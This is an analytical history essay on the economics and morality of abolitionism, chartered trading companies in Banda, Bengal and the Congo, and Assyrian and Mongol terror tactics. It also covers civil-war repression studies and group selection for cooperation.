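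Haskell argued that commerce expanded what people thought was within their power. Merchants had to keep promises for years, plan far ahead and work out how a decision in London would affect people across an ocean. People who had learned to act at a distance in business could also imagine doing so for moral reasons. In the sugar boycott of the early 1790s, for example, campaigners asked shoppers to connect the sugar in their tea with the whipping of the enslaved people who produced it. Because Haskell's explanation is based on learning, it does not require abolition to have been profitable.

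Haskell was arguing against Davis, who had proposed that abolition served the interests of British employers, often without their realising it. In Davis's view, abolitionists made wage labour look free and fair, however harsh it was, by treating slavery as the great injustice. According to the Berkley Center's *Adam Rothman's Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, Haskell objected that class interest could not explain where abolitionism came from or why it became effective. Davis replied that he had instead been trying to explain why powerful people came to accept a movement others had started.

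Davis gave a version of his view in The New York Review of Books. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, some eminent writers had recommended enslaving British beggars. By the late eighteenth century, employers were finding that people would work for wages to buy sugar, tobacco and cotton cloth. Forced labour then began to seem unnecessary as well as wrong, and both employers and workers could condemn it in the colonies. If Davis is right, demand for goods that slaves produced helped turn the British against slavery.

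John Ashworth's essay, collected with the others in *The Antislavery Debate*, edited by Thomas Bender, places more weight on the spread of wage labour than on markets in general. As more people sold their labour, he argued, they came to value the family and the individual conscience as protection against a society run on self-interest. Slavery violated both, since an owner could sell a man's wife or forbid him to worship. Ashworth's account fits the timing better than Haskell's theory, because long-distance trade was centuries older than abolitionism. Slave traders were also as practised as anyone at calculating distant consequences.

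The Dutch are also difficult for Haskell to explain. Adam Smith praised their honesty, and they had traded across the world since the early seventeenth century. But the Netherlands never had an abolitionist movement on the British scale, and it kept slavery in its colonies until 1863. Commercial habits may have helped people see their part in slavery, but they were not enough to make people act.

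### Revolts in Haiti and Jamaica

Enslaved people had their own reasons to oppose slavery, independent of markets or sermons. In August 1791 they rose in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and by 1794 France had abolished slavery throughout its empire. Napoleon restored it in other colonies in 1802, but his army failed to reconquer Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. In terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the rebels raised the cost of force so high that nobody could pay for enough of it to restore slavery there.

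Slave buyers elsewhere responded to Haiti's freedom by expanding slavery. The European colonies in the West Indies, the United States and Brazil imported about 771,000 slaves in the 1790s, only slightly fewer than in the record 1780s, even though Haiti, formerly one of the largest buyers, had dropped out. In Britain, fear of revolution helped delay abolition, and Parliament narrowly rejected bills against the slave trade in six of the years between 1795 and 1805. Napoleon's restoration of slavery later helped the abolitionists, who could present their cause as proof that Britain was morally superior to France.

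The Jamaican revolt of 1831 had a quicker effect. It began around Christmas, and its best-known leader was Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon. The planters' militias killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries. As Kaufmann and Pape describe, this disgusted much of the British public shortly before the 1832 election, when voters elected at least 140 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation. The abolitionist leader Thomas Buxton warned the House of Commons that the alternative to emancipation was civil war in the colonies.

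Parliament passed the emancipation act in 1833, but it required former slaves to work for their masters for several more years as "apprentices". Many refused to work under coercion, and Parliament ended the scheme early, in 1838. It is hard to say how much the revolt contributed to emancipation, because the campaign in Britain was already large and electoral reform changed Parliament in the same months. But the revolt made it harder to believe that slavery could continue peacefully.

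### How easily it might have turned out differently

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his history of the British antislavery movement, Brown argues that moral disapproval of slavery was common long before anyone organised against it. People were shocked to learn about the slave trade and then carried on as before. In his account, the American Revolution made slavery a political issue because Britons and Americans began to blame each other for it. Without that quarrel, too many people in the empire would have benefited from keeping quiet.

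Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He also emphasises the role of individuals such as Thomas Clarkson, who joined the campaign in his twenties partly to make a name for himself. Brown says there might still have been a movement if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, but it would have developed differently. He warns that nobody can know how such alternative histories would have turned out.

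William MacAskill drew on Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and went further, suggesting that slavery might still be widespread today if events had gone differently. Twentieth-century history offers some support, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both forced millions of people to work in industrial economies. Modern technology therefore does not rule out slavery. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an International Labour Organization estimate that more than 12.3 million people were in forced labour in the early twenty-first century, although slavery was by then illegal.

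The main objection is that slavery came under attack in several places within a few decades. Vermont's 1777 constitution banned adult slavery, Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. Together with Haiti, these cases contradict Brown's statement that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or power. They suggest that some challenge to slavery was likely even without Clarkson. But the cases were not fully independent, since Quakers campaigned in both Pennsylvania and Britain, and most of these places had few slaves or little of the trade. Worldwide abolition was less certain, because it depended on the country with the strongest navy having voters who cared about the issue.

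### What competition can explain

Competition for customers explains much of slavery's growth but little of its end. A planter who used less force than his rivals had higher costs, and when Britain gave up slavery, its colonies lost market share to Cuba and Brazil. Competition therefore put more humane producers at a disadvantage until governments stopped their rivals from using forced labour.

Competition for workers can weaken coercion, but only if workers can leave. Former slaves in the British West Indies could sometimes farm unused land instead of working on plantations. Dippel, Greif and Trefler explain in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* that planters had reason to lobby for laws to evict and imprison these smallholders, because this left people with fewer alternatives to plantation work. Planters used political power to avoid having to compete for workers by raising wages.

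Rivalry between British parties helps explain why Parliament acted in 1807 and 1833 and why later governments continued the campaign, but it does not explain why voters wanted what they did. The same rivalry served consumers who wanted cheap sugar in 1846, and it could have served the planters if they had controlled more votes. The abolitionists were influential partly because they regarded slavery as a sin and refused to bargain, so politicians could not win them over by offering them something else.

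## Chartered companies that traded and conquered

West Indian planters who wanted to keep their workers from leaving had to ask a government for help, but a chartered company could often act as the government itself. From about 1600, European rulers issued charters that gave groups of merchants a monopoly on their country's trade with a distant region, along with some of the powers of a state.

The States General, the Dutch parliament, chartered the Dutch East India Company in 1602. The charter, translated by Reynders and Gerritsen (2009) in *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, barred all other Dutch ships from sailing east of the Cape of Good Hope for 21 years. Violators would lose their ships and cargo. Any resident could invest as much or as little as he liked. In Asia the company could build forts, keep soldiers, appoint governors and judges, and make treaties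 in the name of the States General. The company owed the States General 25,000 pounds for the charter, and the States General invested that money in the company, so the state became a shareholder too.

The charter let the company recover its losses by whatever means seemed suitable if anyone cheated or mistreated its people, but it did not include a general right to start wars. Dutch politicians also saw the company as a way to carry their war against Spain and Portugal into Asia, and the States General subsidised it for that purpose. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, started with weaker powers, but in 1661 Charles II allowed it to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers.

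### Why force paid

Suppose a company buys 100 sacks of nutmeg a year and sells them in Europe for 20 each. If rival buyers push the price on the islands up to 12, the company makes 800. A fort and garrison would cost 500 a year, but would let the company turn rivals away and make the islanders sell at 4. Its profit would rise by 300 to 1,100, while the islanders would lose 800. If the islanders owned the company, they would not build the fort, but they have no shares or vote in it.

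In this invented example, the fort is worth its cost only if it keeps rivals out. If English ships keep buying at 12, the Dutch company is left with 300 a year after paying its soldiers, while an English company that buys as much and has no fort makes 800. Dutch commanders complained of this. Van Goor's *Empires* quotes Admiral Matelieff's warning about the English and French that "we will bear the costs, and they will reap the fruits". One solution was to drive the English out, which gave the English a reason to arm as well.

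Many shareholders complained that these wars consumed the profits, and some sold their shares and helped foreign kings found competing companies. But the charter let investors withdraw their capital only after ten years, and selling a share did not reduce the money the directors controlled. Sending a letter from Amsterdam to Java and getting a reply could take well over a year. Distance mattered mainly because it left decisions to directors and officers whom the shareholders could hardly control.

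### The conquest of the Banda Islands

The Banda Islands, about 2,000 kilometres east of Java, were then the world's only source of nutmeg and mace. Van Ittersum explains in *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands* (2016) that the islanders had come to live by the spice trade and bought rice from Javanese merchants. In 1609 the Dutch admiral Pieter Verhoef landed soldiers and began to build a fort. The Bandanese invited him to negotiate, then ambushed and killed him. His successor declared war and soon obtained a treaty that bound the islanders to sell all their nutmeg and mace to the company, although the leaders of two islands had not agreed to it.

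Competition at first benefited the Bandanese. According to van Goor, rival buyers had created a seller's market, and the islanders sold to the highest bidder regardless of their contracts. Company officers treated this as a reason for conquest. In 1612 Jacques l'Hermite, who had run the company's trading post at Banten on Java, recommended conquering Banda and expelling its people.

Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who had sailed with Verhoef's fleet, argued in 1614 that "we cannot carry trade without war nor war without trade", according to the Western Australian Museum's *Ruthless dominance in the Far East*. He wanted armed ships and soldiers to secure the trade, and profits from trade between Asian ports to pay for the company's settlements. In 1615 the directors advised their officers to exterminate the Bandanese if they resisted.

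Some islanders turned to the English for protection. In 1616 the people of Pulo Run promised all their spices to the English company and became subjects of James I, but the English sent too little help. Coen, by then governor-general, arrived in February 1621 with sixteen warships and nearly a thousand soldiers. After conquering the largest island, he had 48 Bandanese leaders executed and almost 800 of their relatives shipped to Java as slaves. The Dutch company divided the land among European tenants, many of them its former soldiers, and imported slaves to grow the nutmeg.

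Van Ittersum estimates that about 1,000 of Banda's original 15,000 inhabitants remained. The other 14,000 include people who starved, escaped or were enslaved by the Dutch, as well as those who were killed. The history website Histori Bersama objects to the common claim that Coen murdered 14,000 people, because descendants of the refugees still live on the Kei Islands. The original population is also an estimate, but on any of these figures Banda lost most of its people.

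The directors wrote in 1622 that Coen should have used milder means, yet he served a second term as governor-general from 1627. Van Goor thinks Coen's policy succeeded because it gave the Dutch a near-monopoly of the finest spices. But in 1632, for example, the company spent about 50,000 guilders more on Banda than it took in there, not counting its profit from selling nutmeg in Europe. *Decay or defeat* is more sceptical about the company's early campaigns in general, many of which were defeats or wasted men, ships and money.

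Clulow and Mostert (2018), in *The Dutch and English East India Companies*, contrast the Dutch East India Company's conduct in Banda with its conduct in Japan, where the authorities confined its traders to a tiny artificial island and the company obeyed. The company had the same charter and shareholders in both places, but only Japan was strong enough to refuse its terms.

### From trader to tax collector in Bengal

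For more than a century the English East India Company bought cloth, silk and saltpetre in Bengal with the permission of the Mughal emperors and their governors, the nawabs. In the 1750s it strengthened its fort at Calcutta because it expected war with the French, whose own company was nearby. The nawab Siraj ud-Daula had not agreed to the fortifications, and he captured the town in 1756. Robert Clive recaptured it for the company, conspired with the nawab's general and bankers, and defeated the nawab at Plassey in 1757.

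The general, Mir Jafar, became nawab and rewarded Clive and his colleagues with enormous presents. Over the next few years, company officials found they could make more money by replacing one nawab with another. In 1765, after another company victory, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. The company used much of this revenue to buy the goods it shipped to Britain, so Bengalis were in effect paying for their own exports.

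The company also used its power to lower the prices it paid. William Bolts, a former employee, claimed in 1772 that its agents forced weavers to sell for 15 to 40 per cent less than the market price. Bolts had a grudge because the company had deported him from Bengal. But Warren Hastings, a company official who later governed Bengal, had complained in 1762 of similar oppression by British traders' agents.

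The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and by the following summer people were starving. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Later writers put the toll at about ten million. The East India Company nevertheless collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. Hastings explained that it had "violently kept up" the revenue, partly by making survivors pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

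Historians disagree about how many people died and how much the company was to blame. Nobody had counted the population, and Hastings was in Madras during the worst months. The historian Rajat Datta studied district records and found that much of eastern Bengal escaped the famine. He put the deaths nearer to 1.2 million. In the company's defence, the drought was severe, the company's few British officials knew little about the countryside, and the nawab's officials still collected most of the taxes. The company also banned hoarding and paid for some relief. But it bought rice for its soldiers while people starved, and critics accused its employees of buying grain to resell at famine prices.

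Adam Smith thought the drought would probably have caused a severe shortage anyway, but that the company's restrictions on the rice trade had perhaps turned the shortage into a famine. The tax record seems more damaging, because it shows that the company took money from people who needed it for food. Hastings had some reason to make his predecessors look bad, but he was reporting to his own employers, who could check the figures.

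### Rubber concessions in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892, soon after the pneumatic tyre had raised demand for rubber, he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the exclusive right to collect it in parts of the north. He held a majority stake in both. Lowes and Montero report in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* that each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. In one area, collecting that much took ten days out of every fourteen.

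Company agents earned more if they collected more rubber, and they used armed sentries to enforce the quotas. The sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed people who fell short, or held their families hostage. Sentries had to bring back a human hand for each bullet they used. They also killed or replaced uncooperative village chiefs. Historians estimate that the Congo lost about ten million people, half its population, between 1880 and 1920. The figure is uncertain because there was no early census, and it includes deaths from famine and disease.

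By 1905 the wild rubber in the region was nearly exhausted. The companies had little reason to preserve the vines or spare the collectors, because plantations in other countries would soon undercut them.

Europeans had explored little of the interior by 1892, so the contracts defined the concessions by river basins. Lowes and Montero used these boundaries to compare people living just inside them with people living just outside. If the two sides were alike before 1892, a sudden difference at the boundary is probably an effect of the concession. They found no such difference in rainfall, altitude, suitability for malaria or exposure to the Atlantic slave trade. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, however, people inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, where the average was five, and were about 26 per cent less wealthy. Women and children inside were also about nine percentile points shorter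 for their age.

River basins might differ from their surroundings for other reasons, so Lowes and Montero repeated the comparison for the country's other major basins and found smaller gaps in most of them. The results also held when they accounted for neighbouring places being similar, which was Kelly's main concern about such studies. They could not measure how many people fled across the boundary during the rubber years, but they calculated that migration could explain the whole gap only if an implausibly large share of the most able people had left.

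To find out why the harm lasted, they interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town colonial officials founded after the concessions ended. About half had family villages inside the old concessions. Chiefs in those villages were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than chiefs in the other villages, and they did less to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes.

Unexpectedly, people whose families came from the concessions said they trusted others more, felt closer to them and were more in favour of sharing income. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers had learned to rely on one another because their chiefs no longer helped them. During the rubber years, for example, men of the same age formed mutual aid pacts while they searched the forest. In the slave trades, neighbours and relatives had often betrayed the victims, whereas the rubber companies recruited most of their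 sentries from other regions. This may explain why the violence of the rubber companies seems to have increased trust while that of the slave trades seems to have reduced it.

The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on schooling. The difference in trust is statistically clear when the comparison includes villages up to 100 kilometres from the boundary, but not when it includes only the nearest ones. In the dictator game, participants from both groups gave about 45 per cent. In another game, they decided how much of a stranger's earnings to take, and people from the concessions took 5 to 7 percentage points more. Lowes and Montero interpret this as support for sharing, but it could also mean less respect for other people's earnings, since the players kept what they took. Lowes and Montero also warn that villagers who look after one another may put less pressure on bad chiefs, which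 would help to keep the villagers poor.

### Adam Smith's reply

Smith would not have accepted such companies as evidence against trade. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he called the government of an exclusive company of merchants perhaps the worst of all governments. The East India Company ruled Bengal, so it would collect more tax if Bengal prospered, but it also traded there and gained when Bengalis sold cheaply. Smith thought its interest as a merchant usually won. The company's officials hoped to make a fortune and go home, and once they had left, he wrote, they would not care if an earthquake swallowed the country.

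In 1730 the company complained to Parliament that competition raised the price of goods in India and lowered it in England. Smith replied that economic policy should aim for just these effects, because they encouraged producers and gave consumers cheap goods. The early history of Banda supports him, since the islanders earned more when the Dutch had to bid against other buyers. Evidence from the Congo does too. Land just outside the two concessions remained open to traders of all nations, and people there are now better off than those inside. But the concession companies also had militias and official permission to use force, so the comparison cannot show how much of the harm came from monopoly alone.

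Banda is also a problem for Smith's argument, because the monopoly there grew out of competition. The Dutch company's charter barred other Dutch merchants but not the English, so the company used soldiers to keep the English out. When it took the largest island in 1621, its men seized the English merchants' goods and, as Scroll.in reports, tied the chief merchant to a stake. Two years later, Dutch officials on Ambon tortured and beheaded ten Englishmen for an alleged plot. Smith could fairly answer that these companies were fighting over a monopoly and not competing in an open market, but no authority in the region was strong enough to make both companies keep the market open.

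The Royal African Company is a harder case for him. From 1672 it had a monopoly on English trade with West Africa, where it kept forts and bought captives, and by the 1720s it had shipped roughly 150,000 people into slavery. Independent merchants campaigned against the monopoly as a violation of their freedom to trade. In 1698 Parliament opened the trade to any English merchant who paid a 10 per cent duty towards the forts. British ships took about 270,000 captives from Africa in the last quarter of the seventeenth century and about 410,000 in the next 25 years. Demand for sugar was also rising, so the change in the law explains only part of this growth, but opening the trade did not protect the captives.

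The East India Company kept conquering territory after it lost its monopoly. Parliament opened most of the Indian trade to other British merchants in 1813 and ended the company's commercial business in 1833. The company still had an army and tax revenue, and in the 1840s it annexed Sindh and the Punjab. Adam Smith was right that monopoly hurt producers, but whether the people trading with the company could refuse its terms mattered more.

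### Parliament and the trial of Warren Hastings

The shareholders did little to restrain the East India Company in Bengal. Smith observed that many people bought its stock because the vote gave them a say in appointing "the plunderers of India". Parliament had a financial interest in the company, because from 1767 the government took £400,000 a year from it. Parliament intervened decisively only after the company ran out of money in 1772 and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 placed a governor-general and council over the company's territories, set up a royal court in Calcutta and banned officials from accepting presents. In 1784 another act put the company's political decisions under a government board and declared that conquest in India was contrary to the nation's wishes and honour.

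The politician Edmund Burke wanted to hold someone personally responsible, and he persuaded the House of Commons to prosecute Hastings, the first governor-general. The trial opened before the House of Lords in 1788. The charges included taking bribes and extorting money from the raja of Benares and from the mother and grandmother of the ruler of Awadh. Hastings argued that he had needed the money for the company's wars, and that Indian rulers had always held arbitrary power. Burke called this defence "geographical morality", the idea that an act that was wrong in England could be right in Bengal. His argument rested on moral universalism and had nothing to do with profit.

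The Lords acquitted Hastings of every charge in 1795. He was in some ways an odd defendant, since he had tried to curb some of the abuses he inherited. The trial may have frightened other officials, but its effect is hard to separate from that of reforms made in the same years. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, raised salaries and stopped tax collectors from trading on their own account, so officials had less need and opportunity to extort money. The ban on conquest was much less effective, and between 1798 and 1805 the company took control of much of India by war.

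Outside pressure also came late in the Congo. The British consul Roger Casement collected testimony about killings and mutilation, and public condemnation helped drive out Abir and Anversoise in 1906, although by then there was little rubber left to collect. Belgium took over the colony in 1908, and its officials announced a break with Leopold's methods. *After Red Rubber* describes three cases in one forest district between 1908 and 1914 in which companies, soldiers and an official continued to abuse local people.

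## Conquerors who gained from brutality

The Dutch company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the Bandanese for the sake of one crop. A conqueror who still has many cities to take has another reason to be brutal, because news of a massacre may persuade the next city to surrender. He could profit from a reputation for cruelty, much as medieval merchants profited from a reputation for honesty, as long as people also believed that he would spare those who gave in.

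### What a besieged city has to weigh

Suppose a city has a chance q of holding out. Staying free is worth V to its people, surrendering is worth S, and they suffer a loss L if the attackers storm the walls. Fighting is worth qV − (1 − q)L on average, and they will fight if this is more than S. Let q be 0.4, V be 100 and S be 30. If L is 0, fighting is worth 40, so they fight. If the attackers usually kill the people of a city they have stormed, L might be 50. Fighting is then worth 40 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, which is less than S, so they surrender.

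Cruelty changes only some cities' decisions. With these figures, a city with less than a 30 per cent chance of holding out would surrender even if L were 0, and one with more than about a 53 per cent chance would fight even if L were 50. The attackers could also offer better terms, since the city in the example would surrender without any threat if S were above 40. But they would have to honour those terms at every city, whereas a threat uses few of their resources when it works. When it fails, they must either back down or destroy a city that could have paid taxes. They may still destroy it if other cities are watching, much as Adam Smith's dealer gave up a quick profit to protect his reputation.

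Terror also fails if surrender seems too dangerous. Suppose L is 50 and the people think there is a chance p that the attackers will kill them after they surrender. Surrender is then worth 30(1 − p) − 50p, or 30 − 80p. If p is above 0.25, this is less than the 10 they expect from fighting, so they will fight. A more terrible massacre may not help the attackers, because if p is above 0.6 the people are more likely to die by surrendering than by fighting.

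### Stakes outside Assyrian sieges

The kings of Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, built an empire between the ninth and seventh centuries BC and boasted of their cruelty. In 882 BC the people of Suru, a client city in Syria, killed their pro-Assyrian ruler and replaced him with an outsider. King Ashurnasirpal II marched on the city, and according to his annals, translated in Oracc's *Ashurnasirpal II 001*, its nobles and elders came out, clasped his feet and said, "If it pleases you, kill! If it pleases you, spare!"

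Ashurnasirpal II spared those in Suru who submitted and put a local man in charge, as the historian Karen Radner (2015) explains in *High visibility punishment and deterrent*. But he had the rebel nobles flayed on a tower opposite the city gate, displayed their skins and bodies there, and sent the usurper to Nineveh for the same punishment. The people of Suru could see that he treated those who submitted differently from those who had rebelled.

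In 866 BC Ashurnasirpal besieged Amedi, now Diyarbakır in Turkey. His soldiers impaled living captives around the city, piled severed heads in front of its gate and cut down its orchards. Besiegers felled fruit trees and killed captives gradually, so the defenders could see their losses grow each day and stop further losses by surrendering. Radner reports that Amedi submitted, as did the town of Uda after similar treatment.

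In 879 BC the king destroyed the city of Pitura without seeking its surrender, and his troops burned its boys and girls. Radner thinks he meant this as a message to the surrounding land of Dirru. His army then subdued Dirru's fifty cities, but it is not clear how many of them gave in out of fear. There is better evidence that fear spread from early in his reign. While he was collecting tribute in one mountain district, people from two others brought him horses, silver and gold. He attributed this to the overwhelming radiance of his god, but they had probably also heard about the towns he had just burned.

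Historians have to allow for the kings' wish to look terrifying. One of Ashurnasirpal's inscriptions records 700 men impaled at Pitura, and another records five. Scholars have usually treated the lower figure as a mistake, but Radner argues that the mistake is 700, which an engraver copied from the next line, about a different battle. If she is right, there is no evidence that the Assyrians ever impaled people in large numbers. They impaled a few victims where many people would see it, and killed many more by other means.

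The carved reliefs in Assyrian palaces are also one-sided. They never show an Assyrian soldier wounded or killed, according to COJS's *Grisly Assyrian Record of Torture and Death*. Paul Collins notes in *Gods, Heroes, Rituals, and Violence* that scholars have traditionally thought these scenes were meant to intimidate. However, the envoys and tribute bearers who visited the palace had already come to terms. A besieged city would have learned more from refugees and the stakes outside its walls than from the reliefs. We also cannot learn from Assyrian sources how often terror worked, because a king had little reason to record the sieges where it failed.

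Terror did not stop people from resisting together. In 853 BC about a dozen rulers, including the kings of Damascus and Israel, joined forces against Ashurnasirpal's son Shalmaneser III. He claimed a great victory but had to fight the alliance three more times in the next eight years. In the calculation, the alliance raised q. Its members would also have had reason to unite against a milder invader, so it is hard to say how much Assyrian cruelty contributed to their decision.

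### The Mongol offer

In the 1210s Genghis Khan offered to trade with Muhammad, the shah of Khwarazm, who ruled much of Central Asia and Iran. According to HistoryNet, the shah's envoy to China had reported mountains of human bones outside a city the Mongols had taken. The stories were exaggerated, but the shah believed them and rejected the offer. One of his governors later killed a caravan of merchants from Mongol territory, and Genghis invaded in 1219. The Mongols' reputation for savagery may have made peaceful trade harder to arrange, although the shah also had his own ambitions.

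The Persian official Juvaini wrote the fullest account of the invasion, *The History of the World-Conqueror* (translated in 1958), in the 1250s while working for the Mongols. He reports that when the Mongols demanded submission, they wrote that only God knew what would follow a refusal, rather than threatening people with the size of their army.

The Mongols' envoy to the small town of Zarnuq promised its people that their lives and property would be safe if they obeyed, and warned that otherwise the plain would become a sea of blood. When they surrendered, the Mongols levelled the citadel, took the young men to help attack Bukhara and let everyone else go home. At Nur, the Mongols looted the houses but left people the animals they needed for farming. Genghis asked what tax the town had paid the shah and demanded the same amount, 1,500 dinars. The people raised half of it from the women's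 earrings. The city of Tirmiz refused to submit, and when the Mongols stormed it after eleven days, they killed everyone.

The Mongols did not always honour a surrender. The leading men of Balkh came out with presents, but Genghis ordered the inhabitants onto the plain, supposedly for a census, and had them killed. According to Juvaini, the Mongols did not trust the city to stay loyal because the shah's son Jalal al-Din was still fighting nearby. At Ghazna, which had also submitted, they spared only the artisans. At Merv in 1221, Genghis's son Tolui gave the governor reassuring promises, then had almost everyone killed, sparing 400 artisans and some children.

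The Mongols, who were mostly herders, spared skilled workers because they needed what those workers could make. This kind of complementarity protected only people the conquerors could not easily replace.

The massacre did not make Merv obedient. That November the Mongol governor camped outside the walls with artisans he was taking to Bukhara. Some inhabitants thought he had heard news of the sultan and was about to flee, and they rebelled, apparently because they thought their chances of winning had improved. Five thousand soldiers later retook the city and, according to Juvaini, killed another 100,000 people. Even then, a Turcoman leader gathered ten thousand followers there and spent six months raiding Mongol supplies. People who had seen that surrender did not protect them had less reason to keep the peace, though hope of rescue and plunder also attracted fighters.

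Juvaini's death tolls are not credible. He reports that a respected cleric and some companions counted more than 1.3 million dead at Merv in thirteen days and nights, which is more than one body every second without a pause. According to the Wikipedia article *Mongol invasion of Khorasan*, modern historians think the city could have held only a fraction of the reported population. Juvaini himself left out the death toll for one city because he did not believe it. He had reason to flatter his employers, and huge death tolls may have suited them by making their next threat more frightening.

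*Destruction under the Mongol Empire* traces the often repeated figure of 40 to 60 million deaths from all the Mongol conquests to a 1978 population atlas. A death toll estimated by comparing populations before and after a conquest can also include victims of famine and disease, as well as people who fled or whom later officials failed to register. Still, the destruction was real enough at Merv that people eventually built a new town well away from the ruins.

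### Toleration and safe roads

The same regime protected merchants and many religions. Genghis posted guards on the roads and gave traders safe conduct. Juvaini writes that he followed no religion himself, honoured the learned of every faith and ordered his descendants to treat all sects alike. But when the Mongols took Bukhara, they threw the Korans out of their cases in the main mosque and used the cases as mangers. They tolerated Islam once Muslims had submitted, but did not let it hinder conquest.

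Gibbon made Mongol religious toleration famous in the eighteenth century. Christopher Atwood, in *Validation by Holiness or Sovereignty*, points out that Gibbon was using the Mongols to criticise medieval Europe, so his picture may be idealised. Atwood describes the policy as a political theology in which rulers supported many religions and accepted that the followers of each prayed to the same heaven. Brack (2022), in *Chinggisid pluralism and religious competition*, argues that older Inner Asian traditions of ruling diverse subjects cannot fully explain the policy. It allowed Muslims, Christians and Buddhists to serve the Mongols without giving up their faith.

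The Mongols needed people from the lands they had conquered to run the empire. Juvaini's grandfather had been finance minister to the shah. Juvaini's father fled from the Mongols in the early 1230s, but the officer who caught him treated him with honour, and the Mongols soon made him their own finance minister. Juvaini himself governed Baghdad. The Mongols put Mahmud Yalavach, who was from Khwarazm, and his son in charge of Transoxania, the region around Bukhara and Samarkand. The two men abolished forced army service and reduced irregular taxes.

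Juvaini thought that by 1260 parts of Transoxania were as prosperous as before the invasion. But he believed the population of Khorasan, the region that included Merv, would never recover to a tenth of its former size. He explained that the Mongols had generally killed and looted only once in Transoxania, whereas they had attacked the towns of Khorasan repeatedly. Juvaini worked for the Mongols and had reason to praise their officials, but his comparison shows how much tax revenue a ruler could lose through terror.

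### Deterrence and backlash in civil wars

Research on modern civil wars provides better data on how people respond to terror, although a government fighting rebels is in a different position from a foreign conqueror. During Russia's war in Chechnya, its artillery sometimes shelled populated areas at random. Siroky and Dzutsati describe barrages that began on random days and lasted for varying times, without any sign of enemy movement. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), the political scientist Jason Lyall compared villages shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that the army had not shelled. He found that insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others.

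The comparison is more convincing than most because the shelling was partly random. But fewer attacks near a village do not mean that its people accepted Russian rule. Fighters may have left, or survivors may have taken revenge later or elsewhere.

Other studies have found a backlash. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas reported in 2011 that American bombing in Vietnam helped the Viet Cong gain control of hamlets. Bombs fall on loyal and disloyal people alike, so for people facing the same choice as a besieged town, surrender becomes almost as dangerous as resistance.

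Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, tries to reconcile these findings. In his theory, civilians support whichever side is less likely to get them killed. A government that punishes many innocent people drives other civilians towards the rebels, unless it uses so much force that the rebels cannot replace their losses. Moderate violence should therefore increase rebellion, and extreme violence should suppress it.

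Zhukov tested this with monthly records from Chechen districts between 2000 and 2012. One model predicted fewer than one rebel attack in the month after the government used no violence, 18 attacks after 100 government operations, and fewer than one again after 250. He found a similar rise and fall in most of the 71 countries he studied (60 to 96 per cent, depending on the data and the model).

The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because governments rarely used that much violence. Chechnya averaged 17 operations per district each month. Zhukov's other model predicted 297 rebel attacks just before the turning point, but no district ever recorded more than 64. His count of operations included arrests as well as air strikes, so a month with many operations was not necessarily a brutal one.

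Even if extreme repression works, it may have to continue. Zhukov notes that rebellion returned to Chechnya in the 1990s after two centuries of Russian and Soviet efforts to suppress it, including the deportation of much of the population. He also found that countries with many secret police agencies tended to reach the turning point at lower levels of violence. A government that knows who its enemies are can punish them selectively, which leaves other people with a reason to obey and makes its subjects less likely to die, though they are still not free.

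### When cruelty wins

Selection among states favours cruelty when it lets a conqueror take cities faster than his rivals can and his victims cannot escape or unite against him. Cruelty helps him most while he still has many cities to frighten and can live on plunder. War can also encourage cooperation within the groups that fight it, but the people they conquer may gain nothing from that cooperation.

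We cannot tell how often cruel states have beaten milder ones, because nobody has a fair sample of both. The Persian kings who came after the Assyrians ruled a much larger empire and had a reputation for mercy. But that reputation came partly from propaganda, and Darius I boasted of impaling rebel leaders. Like Ashurnasirpal at Suru, he treated rebels cruelly and gave those who submitted a place in the empire.

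Once a conqueror has to live on taxes, every person he kills is a loss to him. According to the historian Rashid al-Din, Ghazan, a descendant of Tolui who ruled Iran from 1295 and whom Rashid al-Din served as minister, explained this to his Mongol officers. He reportedly told them that he was not on the side of the Persian peasants and would gladly join in robbing them all if it were useful, but asked what the officers would eat the following year if they took the peasants' oxen and seed.

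## Rivalry between groups that rewarded cooperation and rights

Ghazan's officers could live by robbing peasants only if they could rely on one another in battle. A soldier who holds his place while others run may save his side but is more likely to die. Charles Darwin thought courage and loyalty could spread anyway, because tribes with many brave and loyal members would defeat tribes with few. Later researchers have worked out when this would happen, both for traits people inherit and for traits they learn.

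### When self-sacrifice can spread

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. Group A has 80 cooperators and group B has 20, so half of all the people cooperate. Cooperators take risks for others and therefore raise fewer children. A generation later, their share has fallen to 76 per cent in A and 16 per cent in B, which would be 46 per cent overall if the groups were still the same size. But if A has meanwhile defeated B and taken a quarter of its land, A now has 125 people and B has 75. There are then 95 cooperators in A and 12 in B, so their overall share has risen to 53.5 per cent even though it fell within each group.

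Now suppose that A starts with 52 cooperators and B with 48, and that each share again falls by four points. Even if A's people replace B's completely, only 48 per cent of the survivors will be cooperators, down from 50 per cent at the start. Self-sacrifice therefore spreads only if the advantage of belonging to a more cooperative group, multiplied by how much groups differ, exceeds the individual disadvantage of cooperating, multiplied by how much people differ within groups.

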